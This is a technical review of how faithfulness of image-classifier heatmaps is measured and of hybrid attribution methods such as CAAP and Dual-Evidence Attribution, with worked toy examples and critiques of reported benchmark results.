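Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two best-known scores in the paper that proposed RISE. For the deletion curve, one replaces the pixels of an image with a reference, such as black or a blurred copy, starting with the pixels that the heatmap scores highest. For the insertion curve, one starts from the reference and restores the original pixels in the same order. The classifier runs after every step, and the area under the curve of its probabilities is the score. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define this area as the average over all N steps:

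deletion area = (1/N) Σₖ p_c(x with its top k pixels replaced)

A good heatmap should have a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.90, and two heatmaps rank the same five regions differently.

| Regions removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Heatmap B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

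The five probabilities for heatmap A add up to 0.90, and dividing by 5 gives an area of 0.18. Software that joins the points with straight lines also counts the starting value of 0.90, and gets areas of 0.265 and 0.525 for the two heatmaps. The difference between the heatmaps is 0.26 either way, but areas from two programs may not be comparable.

Both areas depend only on how the heatmap ranks the regions. Doubling the top score changes neither area, so they can't show whether a region with twice the score has twice the effect.

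They can also contradict each other. For the zebra score, S = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c, the possible orders fall into three types:

| Order of patches | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, stripes, grass | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Grass, stripes, stripes | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Stripes, grass, stripes | 0.83 | 1.33 |

The order with the best insertion area has the worst deletion area. Because either stripe patch is enough alone, restoring the grass second improves the insertion area, while removing both stripe patches in a row improves the deletion area. Papers often subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a combined score. Here that score is 0.5 for every order, so it can't distinguish them.

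### Overlap with the object

Localisation scores compare the heatmap with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the box. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the heatmap highlights. If a heatmap highlights 200 pixels, 150 of them on an object of 600 pixels, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.25.

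These scores measure agreement with the object, regardless of what the classifier uses. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, a correct heatmap highlights the water and has a precision of 0, while a heatmap that highlights only the bird has a precision of 1. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by using artificial images in which only a known feature predicts the label, but high accuracy on such images doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the intended feature (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*). Localisation tests an explanation only when a separate experiment has shown what the network uses, as with the planted triggers of Casper and colleagues.

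The pointing game is also easy to win by chance. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark, tested 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The objects' boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored about 0.6. The benchmark therefore also measured what share of the attribution fell inside the object's exact outline.

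| Method and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pointing game | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++, pointing game | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad, pointing game | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM, share inside outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad, share inside outline | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

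On Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score even though almost half of its attribution lay outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that takes less compute, Grad-CAM scored worse than a random point. The rank correlation between the methods' pointing scores on two classifiers averaged 0.35 across pairs, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both. A method that did well on a convolutional network may therefore do badly on a transformer.

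Grad-CAM may still represent EfficientViT accurately despite these results. The benchmark attributes the collapse to attention that spreads information from the whole image to every position in the last layer. If so, the evidence for the object may lie at other positions in that layer, and an accurate map of the layer would miss the object too. The benchmark's conclusion about running time has the same weakness, because it relies mainly on the pointing game. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and SmoothGrad 0.02 seconds, and the benchmark found little gain for the extra time.

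The benchmark also included a score that does depend on the classifier, called faithfulness correlation. It replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the sum of their attributions. No method scored above 0.09 on average, and a statistical test found no difference between methods (p = 0.57). This is probably because each set contained only 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, and each image had only 20 sets. With 20 sets, correlations between unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark found standard deviations of 0.22–0.25 for single images. The score was therefore mostly noise and can't be used to distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones at these settings.

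### A test that resembles the method

The deletion and insertion tests are causal interventions on the image. A method that builds its heatmap by removing parts of the image therefore measures nearly the same quantity as these tests, especially if both use the same fill.

For each image, Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) searches for the patch order with the best deletion and insertion scores. Schinagl and colleagues compared it with TIS, which scores patches by leaving out sets of tokens. Under MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 images that the classifier recognises confidently and a blur adapted to each image, MDA won on insertion by 0.856 to 0.761. On all 50,000 validation images, with results averaged over black, grey and blurred fills, TIS won by 0.638 to 0.611. The change of images, the change of fills, or both could have caused the reversal, but it still shows that a method's lead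 can depend on a protocol chosen by its inventors.

Unnatural replacements are a problem for these scores too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the size of the problem for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They computed deletion areas on 116 test scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch's pixels, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer without replacing it.

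| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. The black value lay far outside the range of any scan, so a few black patches in any position probably ruined the prediction. Consistent with this, the random order scored close to 0.333, which would be the average over the three classes if the output no longer depended on the scan at all.

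Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, because the same two methods lead in every column and the differences between them are within the margins of error. The replacement mainly determined whether the test could detect any difference between a good order and a random one. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not hold for better classifiers.

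Their study shows another unfair comparison, between attention rollout, which gives one map for all classes, and Grad-CAM, which gives a separate map for each. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore comes from using a separate map for each class. The averaging may have damaged the maps in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that attention rollout is the better method.

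### Retraining, and filling without retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to make the altered images familiar to the network:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, in all of them.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure how far its accuracy on the altered test images falls below the original network's.

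If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information needed for the task. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did about as badly as random rankings in this test.

ROAR requires a lot of computation because each combination of method and removal level needs its own training run, so ten methods at five levels take 50 runs. A more serious problem is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. For example, every zebra photograph might show stripes in two places, while the original network uses only the left ones. A correct heatmap marks the left stripes, but when ROAR removes them, the new network can learn from the right ones. Accuracy then hardly falls, which makes the correct heatmap look useless.

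The opposite error can also occur if the removed pixels form a hole in the shape of a zebra, because the new network can learn to recognise the hole. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, reduces this leak of shape information by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the hole harder to detect. It tests the original network without retraining. But the fill has much the same weaknesses as a blur, so ROAD reduces the problem of unnatural replacements without solving it.

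### Training an explainer on the score

Schinagl and colleagues go further than MDA and train a separate network, the explainer, to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion areas. The explainer receives an image and a class and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, the classifier runs on partly covered versions of the image, and the explainer's weights are adjusted to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. Sorting pixels has no useful derivative, so the researchers replace it with a smooth approximation.

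They warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding the evidence. Their training therefore covers whole regions, varies the size and position of the grid and penalises isolated peaks. These measures make such patterns less likely, but a good deletion area can't confirm that the measures worked, because the patterns would also improve it.

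| ViT-B/16, 50,000 images | Deletion area | Insertion area | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Trained explainer, three more steps on each image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

The explainer nearly matches TIS in a seventieth of the time, after 4.5 hours of training on four graphics processors. The extra steps in the last row optimise the same two areas for the image being explained, so the improvement from them is weak evidence that the heatmap became more accurate. The tests that the explainer did not train on are more useful. The explainer came first on ROAD, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS, and a close second to MDA on a score that also accounts for the size of the attributions. However, ROAD is another removal test, so it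 shares most of the assumptions of the training objective.

A trained explainer can miss a feature that the classifier learns later, and deletion areas measured on the classifier it was trained on can't reveal this. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses and missed the circle. The circle appeared in the heatmap only after further steps that ran the new classifier.

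The explainer fails this way because it is designed, without the extra steps, to draw a heatmap without running the classifier, except to get the class. Replacing all the classifier's weights with random numbers would not change the heatmap for a given class. Users therefore need to retrain or refine a trained explainer whenever the classifier changes.

### Criteria that choose different winners

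Better fills and more careful protocols would not remove all disagreement, because the scores test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with a model that has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions on three criteria:

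| Attribution | Top two features | Squared error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion, even though the model is fully known and the measurements contain no noise. The attribution in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature. But it scores worst when only its top two features, 1 and 2, are kept, because their effect depends on the other features and alone they produce an output of only 1.

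The model is artificial, so the example proves that such reversals can happen, not that they are common. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that, however common reversals are, a heatmap can be read in several ways, and the purpose of the explanation must determine which reading to test. One reader may take it to mean that the highlighted region is necessary for the prediction, another that the region is sufficient, and a third that the scores predict the effect of changes. Each reading calls for a different test. For example, someone who wants to know whether a hospital tag is necessary for a diagnosis should use deletion, and a poor insertion area would not invalidate the answer.

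### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reduce the question to two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention. If Δ̂ is the predicted change in the logit, Δ the observed change and ξ a tolerance chosen beforehand, agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

*Validity* means that training prepared the model for the intervention, either by including inputs altered in this way or by accounting for them in the training objective. Both conditions apply to a stated family of interventions, such as blanking any one patch or any set of patches.

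The zebra classifier shows why the family matters. The middle columns give each attribution's predicted drop, which is the sum of its scores for the blanked patches.

| Change to the photograph | Gradient × input | Single deletions | Integrated gradients | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank one stripe patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blank both stripe patches | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blank the grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

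No attribution could predict every row correctly, because the first row requires each stripe patch to have a score of 0, while the second requires the two scores to add up to 1.0.

Madsen and colleagues find that gradient methods typically fail agreement, because a derivative describes tiny changes and people usually want to know the effect of removing something. They also find that perturbation methods typically fail validity, because common replacements are unlike anything in the training data. This division is useful, but it has exceptions. Scores from single deletions match the effects of single deletions by definition, but they fail agreement when the two stripe patches are deleted together. Integrated gradients can fail both conditions, since its path runs through faded images that may not have appeared in training.

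The remedies address only one of the two conditions, validity. Retraining in ROAR provides it, but for a new network. Attention masking comes closer to validity for the existing network, though a transformer that never had missing patches in training doesn't strictly meet the definition. Researchers still have to test agreement by predicting the effects of some changes, making those changes and comparing the results with the predictions.

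Madsen and colleagues use these conditions to argue for their own language model, which they trained with masked words so that inputs with words removed resemble its training data. They ran no experiments on images. An image classifier can similarly be trained with missing patches, as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

### Do explanations help people?

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader. The most direct test of whether it helps is to have people predict the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classification, participants succeed when they pick the class that the model predicted, even if it is the wrong bird. This separates understanding the model from knowing about birds. The test also needs a control group that sees no explanations. In the experiment for *VisionLogic* (2025), all participants studied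 images with the model's predictions, but only some also saw explanations. They all then predicted the model's answers from new images alone.

Baer and colleagues tested whether more accurate explanations make people better at predicting an AI's answers. They used artificial time series instead of images so that the 200 participants could not rely on what they saw in the picture. A simulated AI sorted each series into one of two classes according to a known segment, and a heatmap overlapped that segment by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 examples with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

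Participants shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap did worse than those shown heatmaps with 100% overlap, but the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

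These results give little reason to expect that a small gain in a faithfulness score, such as the 0.004 difference in deletion area between the trained explainer and TIS, will matter to users. They don't rule it out, because an inconclusive comparison isn't evidence of no effect, and overlap with a known segment is a different measure from deletion area.

Earlier experiments with images had similar results. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the faithfulness scores of saliency maps and how well people predicted a classifier's output, and for some datasets the link was negative. The methods in that study also differed in how complicated their maps looked, so the result may not reflect a flaw in the scores. Uninformative explanations can still make people's predictions worse. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants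 saw 5 examples and predicted the classifier's output for 7 new ones. Those who received uninformative explanations did worse than those who received none.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a decision alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy improved after the prediction but did not improve further after the explanation (p = 0.96), although the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

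Correcting a classifier is harder to study than predicting its output or using its advice, and there is less evidence on it. The closest test is still the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which saliency maps did not lead people to reject a faulty classifier.

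## Combining intervention and attribution in one explanation

The heatmaps in the dog-breed study showed participants where to look, but not what would happen if the highlighted region changed. A hybrid explanation tries to show both. Attribution locates the relevant region, and gradient-based methods do this quickly. Intervention measures the effect of a change, such as a drop of 1.0 in the zebra logit, but someone must first choose what to change. Combining the two can produce a heatmap of measured effects, or a short list of measured effects with a location for each.

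Hybrid methods differ in how much of the heatmap they test by intervention. Some test every patch, some test only the weights used to compute the map, and some average a tested map with an untested one.

### Measured weights in early hybrids

The first hybrids added up weighted feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, but measured the weights by intervention instead of deriving them from gradients. Score-CAM enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask and takes the class score for the masked image as the weight, which measures how sufficient the unmasked regions are for the class score. Ablation-CAM sets the feature map to zero and bases the weight on the drop in the class score, which measures how necessary the map is.

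Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, draw separate maps for necessity and sufficiency. They remove groups of feature maps or filters, or keep only those groups, and divide each group's effect equally among its members. In a photograph of a dog sled, the sled was necessary and the dog was sufficient. When the network mistook a kingfisher for a related species, the necessity map highlighted the bird's red belly, which is typical of the other species.

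On ImageNet photographs and a VGG16 network, SUNY's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.546, against 0.531 for Score-CAM and 0.502 for Grad-CAM. On bird photographs, its lead over Grad-CAM was only 0.001. The equal division can give credit to the wrong member of a group. In the zebra example, removing one stripe patch together with the grass lowers the logit by 0.5. The grass causes the whole drop, but the stripe patch would get half the credit.

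In all three methods, the intervention tests a whole feature map, while the activations determine which regions the heatmap highlights. If a useful feature map responds to both a dog and a fence, the heatmap highlights both, even if only the response to the dog affects the score.

### Copying patch tokens into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by testing every patch. They published their method, CAAP, in March 2026 and revised the paper in May. CAAP uses no gradients. It is a hybrid because it produces an input attribution in which every value comes from an intervention on activations:

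1. Run a vision transformer on the photograph and store its patch tokens at every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank white image.
3. Choose a patch and take the photograph's tokens for the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it.
4. Run the classifier with the blank image's tokens, but insert the nine tokens from the photograph at each of the first two thirds of the layers, which is 16 of 24 in a large model. The classification token reads from this mixture as usual.
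5. In the remaining layers, let the nine tokens and the classification token update normally. Keep all other tokens at their values from the blank image.
6. Record the probability of the class as the score of the central patch, and repeat for every patch.

CAAP measures sufficiency relative to a blank image. If each token carried information only about its own patch, the zebra's two stripe patches would each score 1 and the grass 0.5, as they do when pasted into a blank image. A high score therefore doesn't show that the prediction would change without the patch.

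Copying tokens and pasting pixels can give different results when a detector responds only to a combination of patches. Suppose the stripe detector activates only when both stripe patches, a and b, are present. Pasting either one into a blank image then has no effect. But if attention has already carried information about patch b into the token of patch a, copying that token can activate the detector and result in a high score for patch a.

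Izadi and colleagues tried four neighbourhoods, and copying a single token gave the worst results, probably because one token among hundreds of blank ones has little influence. The larger, nine-token neighbourhood lowers the resolution, because the neighbourhoods of two adjacent patches share six tokens.

The cutoff at two thirds is a compromise. Up to about the middle layers, patches on the same object increasingly attend to one another, which gathers the evidence for the object. Later, they attend more to the background. Scores peaked when the copying stopped at an intermediate layer. Izadi and colleagues used the same images to study the cutoff and to compare CAAP with other methods. This may favour CAAP, but probably only slightly, since insertion scores changed little over a broad range of cutoffs.

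### Scoring all patches at once

An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the procedure would take 256 runs. CAAP replaces them with one run that contains 256 classification tokens. An attention mask lets each classification token attend to the photograph's tokens in one neighbourhood and the blank image's tokens everywhere else, but not to the other classification tokens. In total, CAAP needs one ordinary run on the photograph and this larger run, because the blank image's tokens are reusable. These two runs also give a map for every class, since each classification token yields all the class scores.

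This shortcut is exact up to the cutoff, because every patch's test uses the same stored tokens. After the cutoff, the nine copied tokens should change differently in each test, but in the paper's description, the parallel run updates only the classification tokens. Although the paper describes the shortcut as exact, an exact implementation would also need separate copies of the nine tokens for each patch.

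### How much the internal copy adds

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on 500 images per dataset. The table gives insertion area minus deletion area on a scale where a probability of 1 counts as 100. The last two rows use the same 3 by 3 neighbourhoods but change only the pixels.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |
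| Best of the ten other methods | 22.79 | 30.97 | 28.51 | 35.77 |
| Pasting the neighbourhood into a blank image | 13.88 | 31.47 | 29.62 | 31.17 |
| Deleting the neighbourhood from the photograph | 10.86 | 11.98 | 20.36 | 18.79 |

The values for pasting are the differences between the paper's insertion and deletion areas. The paper reports smaller differences, such as 14.93 for CLIP, which don't match its own columns and make the benefit of copying tokens look much larger.

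With the corrected values, pasting a neighbourhood into a white image did slightly better than all ten established methods on CLIP and DINOv2. Some of CAAP's lead therefore comes from testing regions against a neutral background, which resembles the evaluation. Copying tokens instead of pixels helps some transformers much more than others, adding about 17 points on ViT-L, 10 on CLIP, 7 on DINOv2 and 2 on DeiT3. On four convolutional networks, an adapted version of CAAP beat simple deletion by only 0.2 to 2.2 points.

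CAAP loses in several comparisons:

- On DeiT3-L, gradient × input with the LibraGrad correction scored 35.77 against CAAP's 33.28. CAAP had the better deletion area but a clearly worse insertion area (64.84 against 69.49). It came first on the small, base and huge versions of DeiT3, so the loss doesn't extend to the whole family.
- On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, CAAP scored 20.33. RISE, which only masks pixels at random, scored 23.13, and the LibraGrad method scored 20.74.
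- In the pointing game on DINOv2-L, CAAP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 41.4% of images, against 45.3% for ViT-CX, another method based on interventions.

The pointing-game loss is weak evidence. The printed margins of error imply that this test used about 128 images, so the two methods' results differ by five images. On CLIP-L, CAAP won the same test by a much wider margin, scoring 74.2% against 56.3% for the next best method.

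### Tokens that carry more than their own patch

In CAAP's test run, the classification token takes input from nine tokens of a photograph and 247 tokens of a white image, a mixture that no single image would produce. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the activations are off-distribution, but maintain that vision transformers seem robust to this and that it does no harm in practice.

The evidence that CAAP's patch scores reflect the image's content is indirect. CAAP's average scores are good, and they changed little when the blank image was black, noisy or an average colour instead of white. Both could be true even if some patches score highly because the mixture of photograph and blank-image tokens activates a pathway that is inactive for ordinary photographs. As a control, an investigator could insert nine tokens from a photograph of another class. If tokens from a photograph of a car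 raise the zebra probability as much as tokens from the zebra do, the score reflects the mixture rather than evidence of a zebra.

A second problem would remain even if the mixture were harmless. Wang and Lu found that a background's influence had usually left the background tokens by about the seventh of 12 layers. In a 12-layer network, CAAP would copy tokens up to the eighth layer. By then, the tokens over a waterbird may contain information about the water around it. Copying them could produce a high score for "waterbird" and a heatmap centred on the bird, even when the classifier relies on the water.

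A high CAAP score therefore means that the information stored at a position is sufficient for the prediction, but that information may not have come from the pixels there. One can test this by replacing the water in the photograph and computing CAAP again. If the scores of the bird's patches fall although their pixels are unchanged, their tokens carry information about the background. CAAP's good localisation scores don't show where the information came from, because a map that highlights the bird scores well in either case.

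### Adding a gradient map to an intervention map

Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA) computes two separate heatmaps and combines them. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues developed it for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel (*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, 2026). They did not test it on image classifiers, although the formula would also work for classifiers.

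The gradient map, A_g, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position of an internal layer. For the intervention map, A_r, the software masks one cell of a grid at a time and records how far the average class probability inside the object falls. It rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and computes for each pixel

A = αA_g(1 + βA_r) + (1 − α)A_r

with α = 0.65 and β = 0.35 by default. The product of the two maps gives extra weight to pixels on which they agree.

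| Gradient map | Intervention map | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 × 0.8 × 1.28 + 0.35 × 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 × 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.35 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

Ranking the pixel with both kinds of evidence first is reasonable, but the order of the other two is hard to justify for someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on. The second pixel scores almost twice as much as the third, even though masking the cell around the second had the smallest effect of any cell and masking the cell around the third had a large effect.

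The best argument for this order is that the grid is coarse. In a cell at the edge of an object, object and background pixels get the same value, and the gradient can separate them. This justifies using the gradient within a cell, but not letting it outweigh the cell's measured effect. One could instead divide each cell's measured effect among its pixels in proportion to their gradients. This would keep the fine detail without changing any cell's total, though it would need testing.

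Agreement between the two maps is also less informative than the formula implies, because both can miss the same evidence. In the original zebra photograph, the gradient and the single deletions both give 0 for each of the two stripe patches and 0.5 for the grass. DEA therefore gives the stripes 0 and the grass the highest possible score.

If the stripes are fainter (a = b = 0.6), their gradient is still zero, but deleting a stripe patch lowers the logit by 0.4, compared with 0.5 for deleting the grass. Suppose the photograph also contains a patch of sky that has no effect on the logit, so that both maps have a minimum of 0 before rescaling. Each stripe patch then gets 0 in the gradient map and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the intervention map, for a combined score of 0.28. The grass gets 1 in both maps, for a combined score of 1.23. Its combined score is more than 4 times that of a stripe patch, although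 deleting it has only 1.25 times the effect.

### The trade in faithfulness, stability and time

Sakib and colleagues compared DEA with its two components and with a version of Grad-CAM on photographs from Pascal VOC and SBD. They masked the top-scoring 20% of pixels inside each object and measured how much the network's confidence in the object fell. They also measured stability, the correlation between the heatmaps before and after a slight change to the image, such as added noise or a shift in brightness.

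The intervention map alone was the most faithful by the masking test, and the gradient map was the most stable and the fastest. DEA ranked between them on both faithfulness and stability. It was more faithful than the gradient map in all 17 sets of runs, but much slower because it needs a separate run for each masked cell. Those same runs are enough to produce the intervention map, which is more faithful than DEA, so DEA is useful mainly to someone who also needs a finer or more stable map.

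Stability is a limited advantage, because a map can be stable and wrong. For example, an edge detector's output changes little when an image gets slightly brighter, but it doesn't explain the classifier's decision. The masking test resembles the way the intervention map is built, so it favours that map.

The methods ranked differently when the top-scoring pixels were restored to a blank image. On SBD, the gain in confidence was 0.226 for the gradient map, 0.114 for DEA and 0.097 for the intervention map. On Pascal VOC, the gains were 0.060, 0.074 and 0.031, in the same order. The gradient map's gain on SBD varied between runs by almost as much as its average, so these differences are uncertain. Still, the intervention map did not keep the lead it had when pixels were masked.

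In the reported results, the combined map was more faithful than the gradient map for any α between 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel that appears in only one map scores αA_g if that is the gradient map and (1 − α)A_r if it is the intervention map, so measured effects get more weight than gradients only when α is below 0.5. Since the intervention map did best on the masking test, lower values of α are worth testing too.

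### Starting a search from a heatmap

A saliency map can also save time without contributing to the final scores. A greedy search for important regions uses many model runs to test regions that turn out not to matter, and starting from the map's highest-scoring regions might avoid some of those runs.

Gu and colleagues show that the starting point of a greedy search matters, but they don't take it from a saliency map. One of their methods, TRACE, divides an image into 64 regions and runs the classifier on 32 random sets of eight regions. It keeps the best seven sets, makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round, and repeats this for five rounds. The greedy search then starts from the best set found. Their other method, CoPAIR, tests larger groups of neighbouring regions, alone and in pairs.

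On a CLIP model with a convolutional network, starting from TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 with 12% fewer runs in total. But the deletion area, where lower is better, also rose, from 0.046 to 0.072. Starting from TRACE therefore gave better sufficient regions but worse necessary ones.

One of their control experiments comes closer to starting the search from a saliency map. They fitted a soft mask to each of 100 photographs, with a value for every region, and started the search from the highest-scoring regions. The insertion area was 0.812–0.821, compared with 0.839 for a search without a starting set and 0.825–0.827 for random starting sets. A plausible ranking of single regions can therefore give a worse starting point than a random set, although they tested only one kind of mask and one classifier.

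In the zebra example, a gradient map could have the same effect. The search would start with the grass and end with the order grass, stripes, stripes, for an insertion area of 1.17. A search from scratch finds one stripe patch first and then the grass, which gives 1.33. It is safer to use a heatmap to decide which regions to test first and let the search reject them. Some low-scoring regions also need testing, in case the gradient has saturated there.

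### From the class to a feature, and from the feature to pixels

The hybrids so far end in a single heatmap for the class. A two-step explanation puts an internal feature in between:

1. Find a unit or a direction that may matter for the prediction. Attribution patching can rank the candidates.
2. Ablate it and measure the drop in the class score.
3. Explain the feature's activation instead of the class score, by finding the parts of the image that raise it.

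The explanation for the zebra is that a stripe detector, h, contributes 1.0 to the score, and that either of two patches is enough to activate it.

An ordinary heatmap can't show the second half of this explanation. The following table compares three possible stripe detectors in an otherwise unchanged classifier.

| Stripe detector | Integrated gradients (stripes, stripes, grass) | Drop when h is set to 0 | h after deleting one stripe patch |
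|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

All three classifiers have the same heatmap, and ablating the detector has the same effect in each. They differ in how they use the stripe patches: in the first, one patch is enough; in the second, each contributes half; and in the third, both are necessary. The two-step explanation adds structure but doesn't make the total more accurate. The difference between the classifiers matters to someone who wants to predict what a classifier will do when a branch hides half of the zebra.

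The third step can fail in the same ways as any other attribution. For the first detector, gradients and single deletions both miss the stripes, while inserting patches into a blank image finds them. Running the network on these altered images takes less computation than it seems to, because each run gives the activations of all internal features, so one set of images can serve every feature under study.

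The investigator also has to check that the stripe patches affect the score through h, because a patch may raise h and still affect the score mainly by another route. One way is to delete both stripe patches while holding h at 1. Here the score stays at 1.5, so the stripes act only through h. If the score had fallen, the stripes would also be affecting it by a route that the explanation leaves out.

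### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Real networks rarely have a unit as tidy as h. One unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one pattern may be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these patterns. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features z, most of which should be zero, and reconstructs x from them:

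z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

loss = mean squared error(x̂, x) + λ · mean(|z|)

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to encode each activation with few features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the image patches that activate it most. To ablate it, they set its value in z to 0, compute x̂ and run the rest of the classifier on it.

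*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) follows the approach of Stevens and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to vision models in 2025. They emphasised that researchers interpreting a feature should intervene on it as well as look at the images that activate it most strongly. A feature can respond consistently to landing gear without influencing the model's answer.

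Sharma trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage produces a 7 by 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position. The autoencoder turned the numbers at each position into 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variance. Sharma then picked eight features that looked meaningful, such as the windows of business jets, the struts between a biplane's wings, and the area around the wing and engines of a Boeing 747.

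For each feature, the experiment used the 50 image patches that activated it most. Sharma blurred the image region, or removed the feature inside the network, and measured the drop in the logit of the correct class.

| Change | Average logit drop | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch where the feature is most active | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 patches around the most active one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
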